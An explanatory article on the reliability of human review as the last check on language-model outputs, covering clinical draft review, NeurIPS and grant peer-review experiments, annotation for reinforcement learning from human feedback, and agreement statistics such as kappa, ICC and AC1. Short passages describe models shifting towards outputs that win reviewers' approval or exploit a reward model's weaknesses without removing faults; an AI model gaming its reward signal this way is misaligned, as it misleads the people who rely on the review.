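# How reliable is human review as the final check on model outputs?

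## What a final human check does and how its reliability is measured

In human review of model outputs, a person reads what a language model has produced and decides whether it can go any further. A language model is a program that learns to write text from a very large body of existing text. Its output can be fluent and still contain a wrong dose or cite a paper that does not exist, so many organisations have a person review it at the end of the process. The *final check* is the last review by a person before anyone releases an output, acts on it or records it as correct.

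### Drafts, papers and labels

The simplest final check is for a person to approve a model's draft, a practice well documented in medicine. Language models draft consultation notes and replies to patients' messages, and a clinician reads each draft, edits it, and signs or sends it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of such replies, found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they sent. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that some edits to notes were cosmetic, but others changed names, medication doses and details of tests. In a live study of 10,679 replies, summarised in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, saved no time on replying,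 and sent longer messages.

*For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *For the record* also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that is not on the page.

Scientific peer review is a much older final check, in which researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), a very large machine-learning conference, describes the steps. The organisers assign papers partly on reviewers' bids for the ones they want to read. Reviewers and authors don't learn each other's names. Each reviewer writes an assessment, rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and adds an overall score from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from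 1 to 5. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a researcher who oversees a batch of papers) makes the decision with a more senior colleague. Reviewers vary in how closely they read a paper. One who picks 3 on the confidence scale, "fairly confident", also declares that the mathematics and other details "were not carefully checked". Under the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), reviewers need not verify every line even of theory papers, where correctness is the main criterion.

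In *annotation*, people label, score or rank model outputs so that developers can train or evaluate a model. Many annotators are crowd workers, and some are specialists. Project staff write guidelines, test them on a small batch, and have several annotators label the same items. They then combine the labels or send disputed ones to an adjudicator. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, James (2026) points out that a flat fee per item rewards speed over accuracy and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements. The outputs don't go to customers, so the human check is less visible, but it is still final because the labels become the record of what counts as a good answer.

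When the labels serve for training, the usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers collect a limited number of them and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict what people would have preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the whole sequence. The language model first learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, because choosing the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The reward model assigns each answer a number $r$, and a standard formula connects those numbers to the choices:

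$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives even odds. A gap of 1 means that annotators should choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two models were asked to name South Africa's president. One answered "Jacob Zuma", the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. That choice pushes the second answer's reward up relative to the first. In the last step, the language model generates answers to new prompts and shifts towards those with high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point so that it does not simply exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *CleanRM* (2026) still describes training a reward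 model and then optimising against it as the standard pipeline.

The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so it does not record whether either answer is correct. An annotator who prefers the less bad of two wrong answers produces the same kind of signal as one who prefers the better of two right ones. If annotators regularly favour a pleasant wrong answer over a blunt correct one, the pleasant answer will get the higher reward after fitting.

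### Agreeing and being right

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists low agreement between reviewers and failure to detect major errors among the known problems of peer review. *Agreement* is the extent to which independent reviewers give the same verdict on the same item. Measuring whether their verdicts are right requires a *reference answer*, the verdict that whoever scores the reviewers takes as correct.

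The four drafts below are invented. Three reviewers judge replies to patients, and all three have the habit of going by tone.

| Draft reply | Reference answer | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt; the dose is correct | Sound | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Curt; the appointment date is correct | Sound | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Warm; the dose is ten times too high | Faulty | Approve | Approve | Approve |
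| Warm; mentions a scan that never took place | Faulty | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The three reviewers agree perfectly, but all twelve of their verdicts are wrong. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same habit would not help. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that several reviewers make on the same item, and an agreement statistic cannot reveal it.

The same thing happens in real cases, in milder forms. James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that time pressure can raise it for the wrong reasons. Social pressure seems to have a similar effect. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private with the area chair, so opinions appeared to converge if judged by the scores alone.

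Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement. If a draft is either sound or faulty and two reviewers give opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. If they split on 20% of drafts, their average error rate must therefore be at least 10%. Agreement is a sensible first measurement because it is easy to measure without reference answers, and a low result is enough to show that there is a problem. This reasoning applies only to questions with a right answer. On matters such as tone or offensiveness, low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the item, or different but defensible standards.

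### Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation

The crudest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict, $P_o$. It flatters reviewers who nearly always say the same thing. Two people who each approve 97% of drafts without reading them will agree most of the time by luck alone. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

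Here $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when reviewers agree less than chance would predict.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 drafts and each stops 30, but only 10 drafts are stopped by both. They both approve 950, so they agree on 960 drafts and $P_o$ is 0.96. By chance they would both stop a draft with probability 0.03 × 0.03 and both approve it with probability 0.97 × 0.97, which makes $P_e$ about 0.942 and kappa about 0.31. Although the reviewers agree on 96% of all drafts, each approves two thirds of the drafts the other stops.

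When one verdict dominates, as "approve" usually does in a final check, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high. If two reviewers approve everything, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It is safer to report the raw counts alongside kappa. James notes that the usual labels for ranges of kappa ("moderate", "substantial" and so on) are not universally accepted. Related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts.

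Scores on a scale need a different tool. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the reviewers or noise:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reviewers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, a measure of spread. The first is the spread between better and worse items, the second is the spread between harsh and lenient reviewers, and the third covers everything else, such as a reviewer having a bad day or disliking one paper's method. With variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, the ICC is 0.33, meaning that a third of the variance in scores comes from differences between items.

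People often misread the ICC for two reasons. First, it has several variants, and some describe the average score of a group rather than one reviewer's score. Averaging over four reviewers divides the second and third variances by four, which raises the ICC for the same invented reviewers to 0.67. Anyone who quotes an ICC needs to say which kind it is, especially if one reviewer will do the job in practice. Second, the ICC depends on the items. If an earlier filter removes the obviously bad ones and the variance between items shrinks from 1 to 0.25, the single-reviewer ICC falls to 0.11, even though the reviewers are no worse at judging.

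### What the check stops and what it releases

Once reference answers exist, three further numbers describe a check:

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{faulty outputs stopped}}{\text{all faulty outputs}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{sound outputs stopped}}{\text{all sound outputs}}$$

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{\text{faulty outputs released}}{\text{all outputs released}}$$

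The first two describe the reviewer, or the *panel* if several reviewers' verdicts go into one decision. The *residual error rate* describes what the recipients get, and it depends on the supply of drafts as well. If a share $p$ of the drafts is faulty, the catch rate is $c$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a reviewer has a catch rate of one third and never stops a sound draft. The reviewer stops about 17 of the faulty drafts and lets about 33 through. Of the 983 drafts that go out, 3.4% are faulty, compared with 5% without review. If the model gets worse and 200 of the 1,000 drafts are faulty, the same reviewer with the same catch rate lets about 133 through, and the residual error rate is 14%.

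Accuracy alone shows little about how well a reviewer catches faults. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, someone who approves them all unread is still right about 950, or 95%. The reviewer who catches a third of the faults scores 96.7%.

Medicine has long assessed diagnostic tests in the same way, and calls the catch rate *sensitivity*. *Binary diagnostic tests* describes a study with 122,355 results, in which 726 cases had the disease. The test found 629 of them, a catch rate of 87%, and raised a false alarm on only 3.2% of the rest. But that 3.2% amounted to 3,885 false alarms, so only 14% of the positive results were genuine. The same can happen in a final check on a good model. When faults are rare, most of the drafts that even a careful reviewer stops may be sound, and someone then has to spend time on them.

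Weaknesses in the reference answers make all of these numbers less reliable. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-written drafts found six omissions and one invention (a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied). Whether the omissions were faults is debatable, since 21 of the 36 relevant notes that six physicians had written by hand left out the same item. The total could therefore be seven faults or one, depending on who decides. The invention was a clear fault, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed it. That is a catch rate of 83%, but it comes from six readers and a single fault, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. To get firmer figures, researchers often add known faults to a text, called *planted errors*, so that the reference answer is beyond dispute.

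### Peer review as a comparison

Researchers have studied peer review for decades, and it resembles the harder kinds of model output review. The readers are supposed to be experts, the texts are long, and a fault can sit in one line of an appendix. Most importantly, there is no answer key. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether claims are "well supported" and whether results are "impactful", which are matters of judgment. The conference's 2025 chairs wrote that when reviewers disagree, the chairs often look for consensus at a higher level, between the area chair and the senior area chair.

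Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and the chairs say that recruiting enough reviewers for that many papers brings in less experienced people and makes the process noisier. Unlike the reviews in older studies, recent ones also cannot be assumed to reflect unaided human judgement. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports that at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were banned from using language models had used one anyway.

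Selecting papers is also a different task from finding errors. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2025, and two referees can disagree about which sound papers to accept without either having missed an error. A clinician reviewing drafts, by contrast, expects to send most of them after a few corrections. Low agreement among referees is therefore weaker evidence about how often reviewers catch errors than it first appears, and experiments that plant errors in papers are a better guide to how well a final check works.

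Conference referees work much more slowly than physicians answering patient messages. ICLR (2026), a third such conference, drew 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four each for the whole cycle. A primary care physician typically spends an hour and a half a day on around 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds each, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*. Results from referees who had weeks to read a paper therefore probably overstate the reliability of a reviewer who works at that speed.

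Finally, a scientist whose paper is rejected revises that paper and perhaps learns something for the next, whereas a language model's developer can train a reward model on thousands of verdicts and use it to change every later output at once. Those changes can win reviewers' approval without removing the faults, so a catch rate measured before such training may no longer hold after it.

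## Measuring agreement among scientific peer reviewers

To measure agreement, an organiser gives the same items to two or more reviewers who work independently and compares their verdicts. If a committee makes the real decisions, the organiser has to duplicate the whole committee. The items should be a random sample, since hand-picked ones are often unusually hard or clear. Reviewers should not know which items are duplicates, and should record their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Duplicating committees takes a lot of work, so most studies compare individual reviewers instead. NeurIPS has duplicated its committees twice, seven years apart.

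### The NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers at random into two groups. They divided the area chairs by hand, so that each side had expertise in every topic. Both committees then took the same papers through the full process, including the authors' replies. Before the results came out, Cortes forecast that the committees would give opposite verdicts on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence forecast 20%. Four papers dropped out, and the verdicts on the other 166 were as follows:

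| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers and split on 43, so raw agreement was 74%. Committee 1 accepted 26% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 27%. If they had accepted those shares at random, both would have accepted a given paper about 7% of the time and both would have rejected it about 54% of the time. Agreement expected by chance is therefore 61%, and

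$$\kappa = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} \approx 0.33$$

The committees' level of agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Most of the public reaction was about the accepted papers. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so rerunning the conference's review process would have replaced about half the programme. Random selection would have replaced about three quarters of it.

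The sample was small, so *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2015) estimates only that between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again if the review had been repeated. The design was also flawed because the area chairs, unlike the reviewers, knew which papers were duplicates and may have treated them a little more leniently.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. This time nobody on the committees knew about the duplicates. Of the 882 duplicated papers that reached the initial review stage, both committees accepted 99 and split on 203, or 23%. The remaining 580 count as agreed rejections, though 118 of them were withdrawn by their authors after seeing the reviews. These counts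 give a kappa of 0.34, or 0.31 without the withdrawn papers. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had added thousands of reviewers since 2014, with no visible effect on consistency.

One weakness of the second experiment is that authors knew they had two sets of reviews to answer. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which may have led the two committees to different decisions on some papers. However, only two of those 50 papers were accepted.

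Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what a stricter or more lenient conference would have done. Area chairs had marked the acceptances that they would not mind downgrading and the rejections that they would not mind upgrading, and had recommended a few papers for talks or "spotlights". Those marks make it possible to move the line and count again:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Improvement on random decisions |
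|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Actual list without marginal acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual list | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual list plus marginal rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

At the strictest setting, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers, with three in common. They would have disagreed on only 48 of the 882 papers, so raw disagreement is lowest where the selection is closest to random. At more lenient settings, a rerun would have replaced a smaller share of the accepted papers, but the share would have fallen only as much as it would under random decisions. The top row exaggerates the effect somewhat, because committees choose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience.

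Lawrence's talk offers an explanation for why selective conferences behave this way. Papers vary continuously in quality, and the acceptance cutoff often falls where they are most closely bunched, so a small difference of opinion is enough to move a paper across it.

### Journals and funding agencies

Journal referees seem to agree no better than conference committees. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 agreement figures from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17.

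They then tested which features of the studies were associated with higher or lower agreement. Scientific discipline, decade, and whether reviewers judged full papers or abstracts made no detectable difference. Nor did hiding the authors' names, but only three of the 44 figures in that analysis came from journals known to do so. The quality of the study did matter. The expected ICC fell from 0.40 for studies of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 for studies of 500, and studies that did not describe their rating scale reported higher agreement than those that did. Together, these two features accounted for 87% of the variation between studies.

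Bornmann and colleagues suspect publication bias, in which small studies that find low agreement tend to go unpublished. If so, their ICC of 0.34 is too high. It falls to 0.23 in a version of their analysis that gives large studies more weight. High agreement among an organisation's own reviewers in a small pilot deserves the same suspicion.

Funding agencies have larger and more complete records. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 reviews in which reviewers scored 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.26, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities.

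In one of their models, the variance between proposals was 80.6 in the humanities and 35.5 in the natural sciences. The remaining variance, from reviewers and noise, was about 157 in the humanities and 134 in the natural sciences. Reviewers' scores for the same proposal differed less in the natural sciences, but the proposals were also much closer in quality, which helps explain why the ICC was lower there.

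A large Norwegian study points the same way. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four funders, where the ICC for a single reviewer ran from 0.18 to 0.29. Their main measure was how far each score lay from the average score for the same application. On that measure the humanities showed the *most* disagreement, and mathematics and the natural sciences the least. This looks like a contradiction of the Austrian ranking, but it is what the Austrian variances would lead one to expect. (Nearly all the Norwegian applications outside medicine came from a single funder, so the pattern may partly reflect how its humanities panels work.)

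Reviewers can appear to agree well on one measure and poorly on another. Those at one Norwegian funder, the Foundation Dam, had the smallest gaps between their scores but also the lowest ICC, because the scores bunched together. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, examined 24,897 proposals for European Union research funding and reported good agreement, with a median deviation of 5.4 points on a scale of 100. Small deviations are reassuring if the score itself matters, but they don't show that reviewers can tell a better proposal from a worse one.

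The most discouraging result comes from research on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. In the slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, team members Carnes and Pier (2017) reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for individual reviewers, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

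The sample of applications limits this finding. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that every application had won funding in real life, some at the first attempt and others after revision. The reviewers therefore had to separate excellent proposals from good ones, and such a narrow range of quality lowers an ICC or alpha by itself.

*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes a reanalysis that tested this explanation. Seven earlier studies had reported ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50, several of them on a restricted set such as the top 18% of applications. With the full range of applications, the ICC rose above 0.6. But these ICCs are for the average of several reviewers. If each application has three reviewers, an ICC of 0.6 for their average corresponds to 0.33 for one reviewer, which is close to the figure for journals. The data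 in the optimistic and pessimistic studies of grant review are therefore more similar than their headline findings suggest.

### When most verdicts are the same

Baethge, Franklin and Mertens (2013), in *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, dispute the claim that referees agree poorly, which they attribute to the use of kappa. They studied 206 manuscripts at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, a German medical journal, and compared every pair of referees who had read the same manuscript. They counted "accept after revision" as acceptance, because in practice the editors choose between inviting a revision and rejecting. Of the 529 pairs, 362 agreed on acceptance, 31 agreed on rejection, and 136 split.

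Raw agreement among the journal's referees was 74%, the same as at NeurIPS in 2014, but kappa was 0.16, about half the NeurIPS figure. Kappa was lower because the referees favoured acceptance 81% of the time, a greater imbalance than at NeurIPS, where committees rejected 74% of papers. That imbalance raises the agreement expected by chance from 61% to 70%, so the journal's raw agreement was only about 5 percentage points above chance, compared with 13 at NeurIPS.

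The effect grows as the verdicts become more lopsided. Suppose two reviewers agree on 92% of items. Kappa is 0.84 if each approves half the items, but only 0.16 if each approves 95% of them. So a kappa from a check that stops one draft in twenty cannot be compared with a kappa from a conference that rejects three papers in four.

Baethge and colleagues prefer a statistic by Kilem Gwet, known as AC1. It has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance agreement:

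$$P_e = 2q(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the average share of positive verdicts. At the journal $q$ is 0.81, so $P_e$ is about 0.30 and AC1 is about 0.63. On the customary scale, this AC1 counts as "substantial" agreement and the kappa of 0.16 as "poor".

AC1 has a serious drawback for anyone running a final check. Its estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one verdict becomes more common, even though that is when two inattentive reviewers will agree most often by luck. If two reviewers each approve 95% of drafts at random, without reading them, they agree on 90.5% of the drafts, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.9.

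The second NeurIPS experiment includes a real example. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers appeared on both lists. The last row below treats the flags as verdicts on all 882 papers.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa's chance agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accept or reject | 74% | 61% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
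| *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, accept or reject | 74% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| NeurIPS 2021, ethics flags | 96% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.95 |

Each committee missed or dismissed nearly nine in ten of the papers the other flagged for ethics concerns, even though their agreement score (AC1) was 0.95, which would satisfy almost any manager. Ethics flags resemble a final reviewer's decisions to stop an output, since both are rare and matter more than approvals.

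Baethge and colleagues also recommend a better remedy, which is to report agreement separately for each verdict. When one referee at the journal favoured acceptance, a second agreed 84% of the time, but when one favoured rejection, the second agreed only 31% of the time. Referees overall favoured acceptance 81% of the time and rejection 19%, so knowing that the first referee favoured acceptance raises the chance that the second did too by 3 percentage points, and knowing that the first favoured rejection raises the chance of a second rejection by 12.

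Baethge and colleagues consider this level of agreement good enough for their editors, who mostly have to decide whether to invite a revision, but it would be poor for a check meant to stop faulty outputs. They are right that kappa depends heavily on the mix of verdicts and that its usual labels are misleading. But their figures still show that most papers rejected by one referee would not have been rejected by another.

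Agreement rates reported separately for positive and negative verdicts also need to be compared with chance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones, and linked this to a tendency to agree more readily on weaknesses. At NeurIPS in 2014, the committees also agreed more on rejections (about 82%) than on acceptances (about 50%), while at the German journal agreement was higher on acceptances. At both NeurIPS and the journal, agreement was higher on the more common verdict, as it would be if everyone had voted at random, and the same effect may partly explain the grant result.

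### Noise or legitimate difference

Low agreement would matter less if it came from reviewers who know different things and apply different but defensible standards. The 2014 scores give a first idea of where the disagreement comes from. Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 1.28 for the papers, 0.24 for the reviewers' strictness, and 1.27 for the remainder, which is one reviewer's particular view of one paper. These variances give an ICC of 0.46 for a single reviewer.

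Differences in strictness explain only a small part of the disagreement between reviewers, and the Norwegian data support this. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing all such differences would reduce the average disagreement by only about 1.5%. Rescaling harsh reviewers' scores is easy, but it would therefore achieve little.

Even 0.46 may be too high. Given those variances, the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each should correlate at about 0.75, but in the experiment they correlated at 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and discuss the paper, which makes their scores more alike than independent scores would be. If so, some of the apparent agreement about quality exists only within each committee.

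The remainder is harder to interpret because it mixes real expertise with haste, mood and misreading, and these can't be separated when a reviewer scores each paper only once. Hesselberg and colleagues borrow two terms from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Pattern noise* is a reviewer's lasting reaction to a particular kind of case, and *occasion noise* is how much that reviewer's verdicts on the same case vary from day to day. An organisation can estimate its occasion noise by putting a few items back in the queue after some weeks and checking whether the same reviewers repeat their verdicts.

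Some researchers regard disagreement among reviewers as a good sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar's view that too much agreement means the reviewers are too alike and some are redundant. They also cite Liv Langfeldt, who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents a wide range of views. By this reasoning, pairing a generalist with a specialist lowers agreement but may improve the decision.

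Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that hand-picked experts would agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed more, by about 15% of the average level of disagreement. Experts may notice problems on which informed people differ, though they may also receive the most complicated applications. Co-authors also disagree about work they know thoroughly. In a survey of NeurIPS authors reported in Communications of the ACM, co-authors who ranked the same pair of their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

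Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since some decisions will be wrong, it is fairer for the errors to vary, because a process that errs consistently can shut out one kind of paper altogether. To check whether the committees had been right, they compared review scores with citations after seven years. The scores of accepted papers had no correlation with citations (0.05), while those of rejected papers had a weak one (0.22). They infer that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. However, citations are a rough guide to quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers by itself makes a correlation hard to find.

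Other disagreements have nothing to do with expertise. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers in the NIH study scored consistently, but different reviewers had no common way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score. Two people could find the same three problems in an application and grade it differently. Nobody benefits from this disagreement, and worked examples of what each score means might reduce it.

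The most direct evidence on why reviewing committees disagree comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The chairs who replied may have been more diligent than those who did not, and both committees responded for only 18 papers.

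The comments described borderline papers and real disagreements about the value of a contribution, but also serious problems that only one committee had found, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. The programme chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, after judging that each had a fatal flaw. A kappa calculated over all the papers does not distinguish missed errors like these from differences in standards or taste.

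The same follow-up would work for reviewers of model outputs. When two reviewers disagree, the organiser would show each one the other's reasons and record whether they disagree about a fact or a standard. If one reviewer stopped a reply because it gave the wrong dose and the other approved it, the second reviewer missed an error, which should count in the catch rate. If they disagree about whether the reply was too curt, the organisation has to decide what standard it wants before it can say that either reviewer was wrong.

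## Measuring agreement among people who rate model outputs

The best-known early figure for agreement among people who rate model outputs comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI used a screening test to pick about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

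*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. This is much lower than the agreement reported above for the same year, but it measures something different. Anthropic chose the workers mainly for the quality of their writing and largely let them use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. It did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

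Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins agree half the time, so these three percentages correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26, ignoring ties.

Agreement depends on the outputs being compared as well as on the raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when they compared a model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model.

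### Expert graders

More recent studies use professionals. In HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reanalyses the verdicts of 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, most of which had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, and kappa is roughly 0.36. The disagreement rate ranged from 19% on criteria about hedging to 30% on criteria about seeking more context.

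*GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from people's jobs. Experts in each occupation compared finished work on 220 tasks without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. They averaged over an hour per comparison and wrote detailed justifications, yet agreed only 71% of the time, slightly less than the InstructGPT contractors. Expertise and time therefore don't guarantee agreement, though the lower figure doesn't show that expertise is useless, because the experts judged much more complex work than the contractors did.

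Two studies from 2026 suggest that agreement between graders depends on the marking scheme. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional work, three experts checked each output against criteria such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance or a required field was present. They agreed 99.8% of the time. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), each grader wrote a separate marking scheme for the same business cases, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores came within ten percentage points of each other. The tasks also differed, so the marking schemes may not explain the whole gap.

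### From near-perfect agreement to almost none

Some of the highest agreement on record comes from Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, and covered simple questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The ICC was 0.996, but that is the reliability of the nine raters' average. The following formula converts the ICC for an average of $k$ raters into the ICC for one:

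$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\text{ICC}_k}{k - (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_k}$$

With nine raters and an ICC of 0.996, the estimated reliability of a single rater is about 0.97, so individual raters were highly consistent with one another. A model that small probably gives many plainly wrong answers, which makes scoring easier. Still, agreement this high on a 100-point scale is rare enough that anyone who finds it in their own data should check that the raters worked separately.

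Comparing answers from better models is harder. In Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, six people judged 120 pairs of answers from six recent models and could choose either answer or call a tie. The researchers dropped one rater who agreed less with the others, and measured the agreement of the remaining five with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

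Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two raters' verdicts on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. For labels, the disagreement is 0 if the two verdicts match and 1 if they differ. For scores, it is usually the squared difference, so the disagreement between a 1 and a 5 is sixteen times that between a 4 and a 5. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. James notes that alpha and Cohen's kappa are equivalent when there are two raters and both label every item.

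Casu and colleagues found an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both raters picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

Both statistics depend on how the researchers labelled the verdicts. They recorded each one as a tie or the name of the winning model, which makes seven labels, although a rater looking at any one pair had only three options. Having more labels lowers the agreement expected by chance, which raises alpha. The five raters agreed on about 56% of verdicts and called a tie 23% of the time. If the six models won equally often, chance agreement with seven labels is about 15% and alpha is 0.48, close to the published value. With three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is about 35% and alpha is only 0.32 for the same judgements. By a similar calculation, when two raters both picked a winner,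 they picked the same one about three times in four, much like the InstructGPT contractors.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports agreement barely above chance. Seven students from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. Each pair was written to the same premise by two models from the same family, such as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The students chose the better story on five qualities, including empathy and authenticity, and then overall; ties were not allowed. On average they agreed on 53.9% of choices, and alpha was 0.07.

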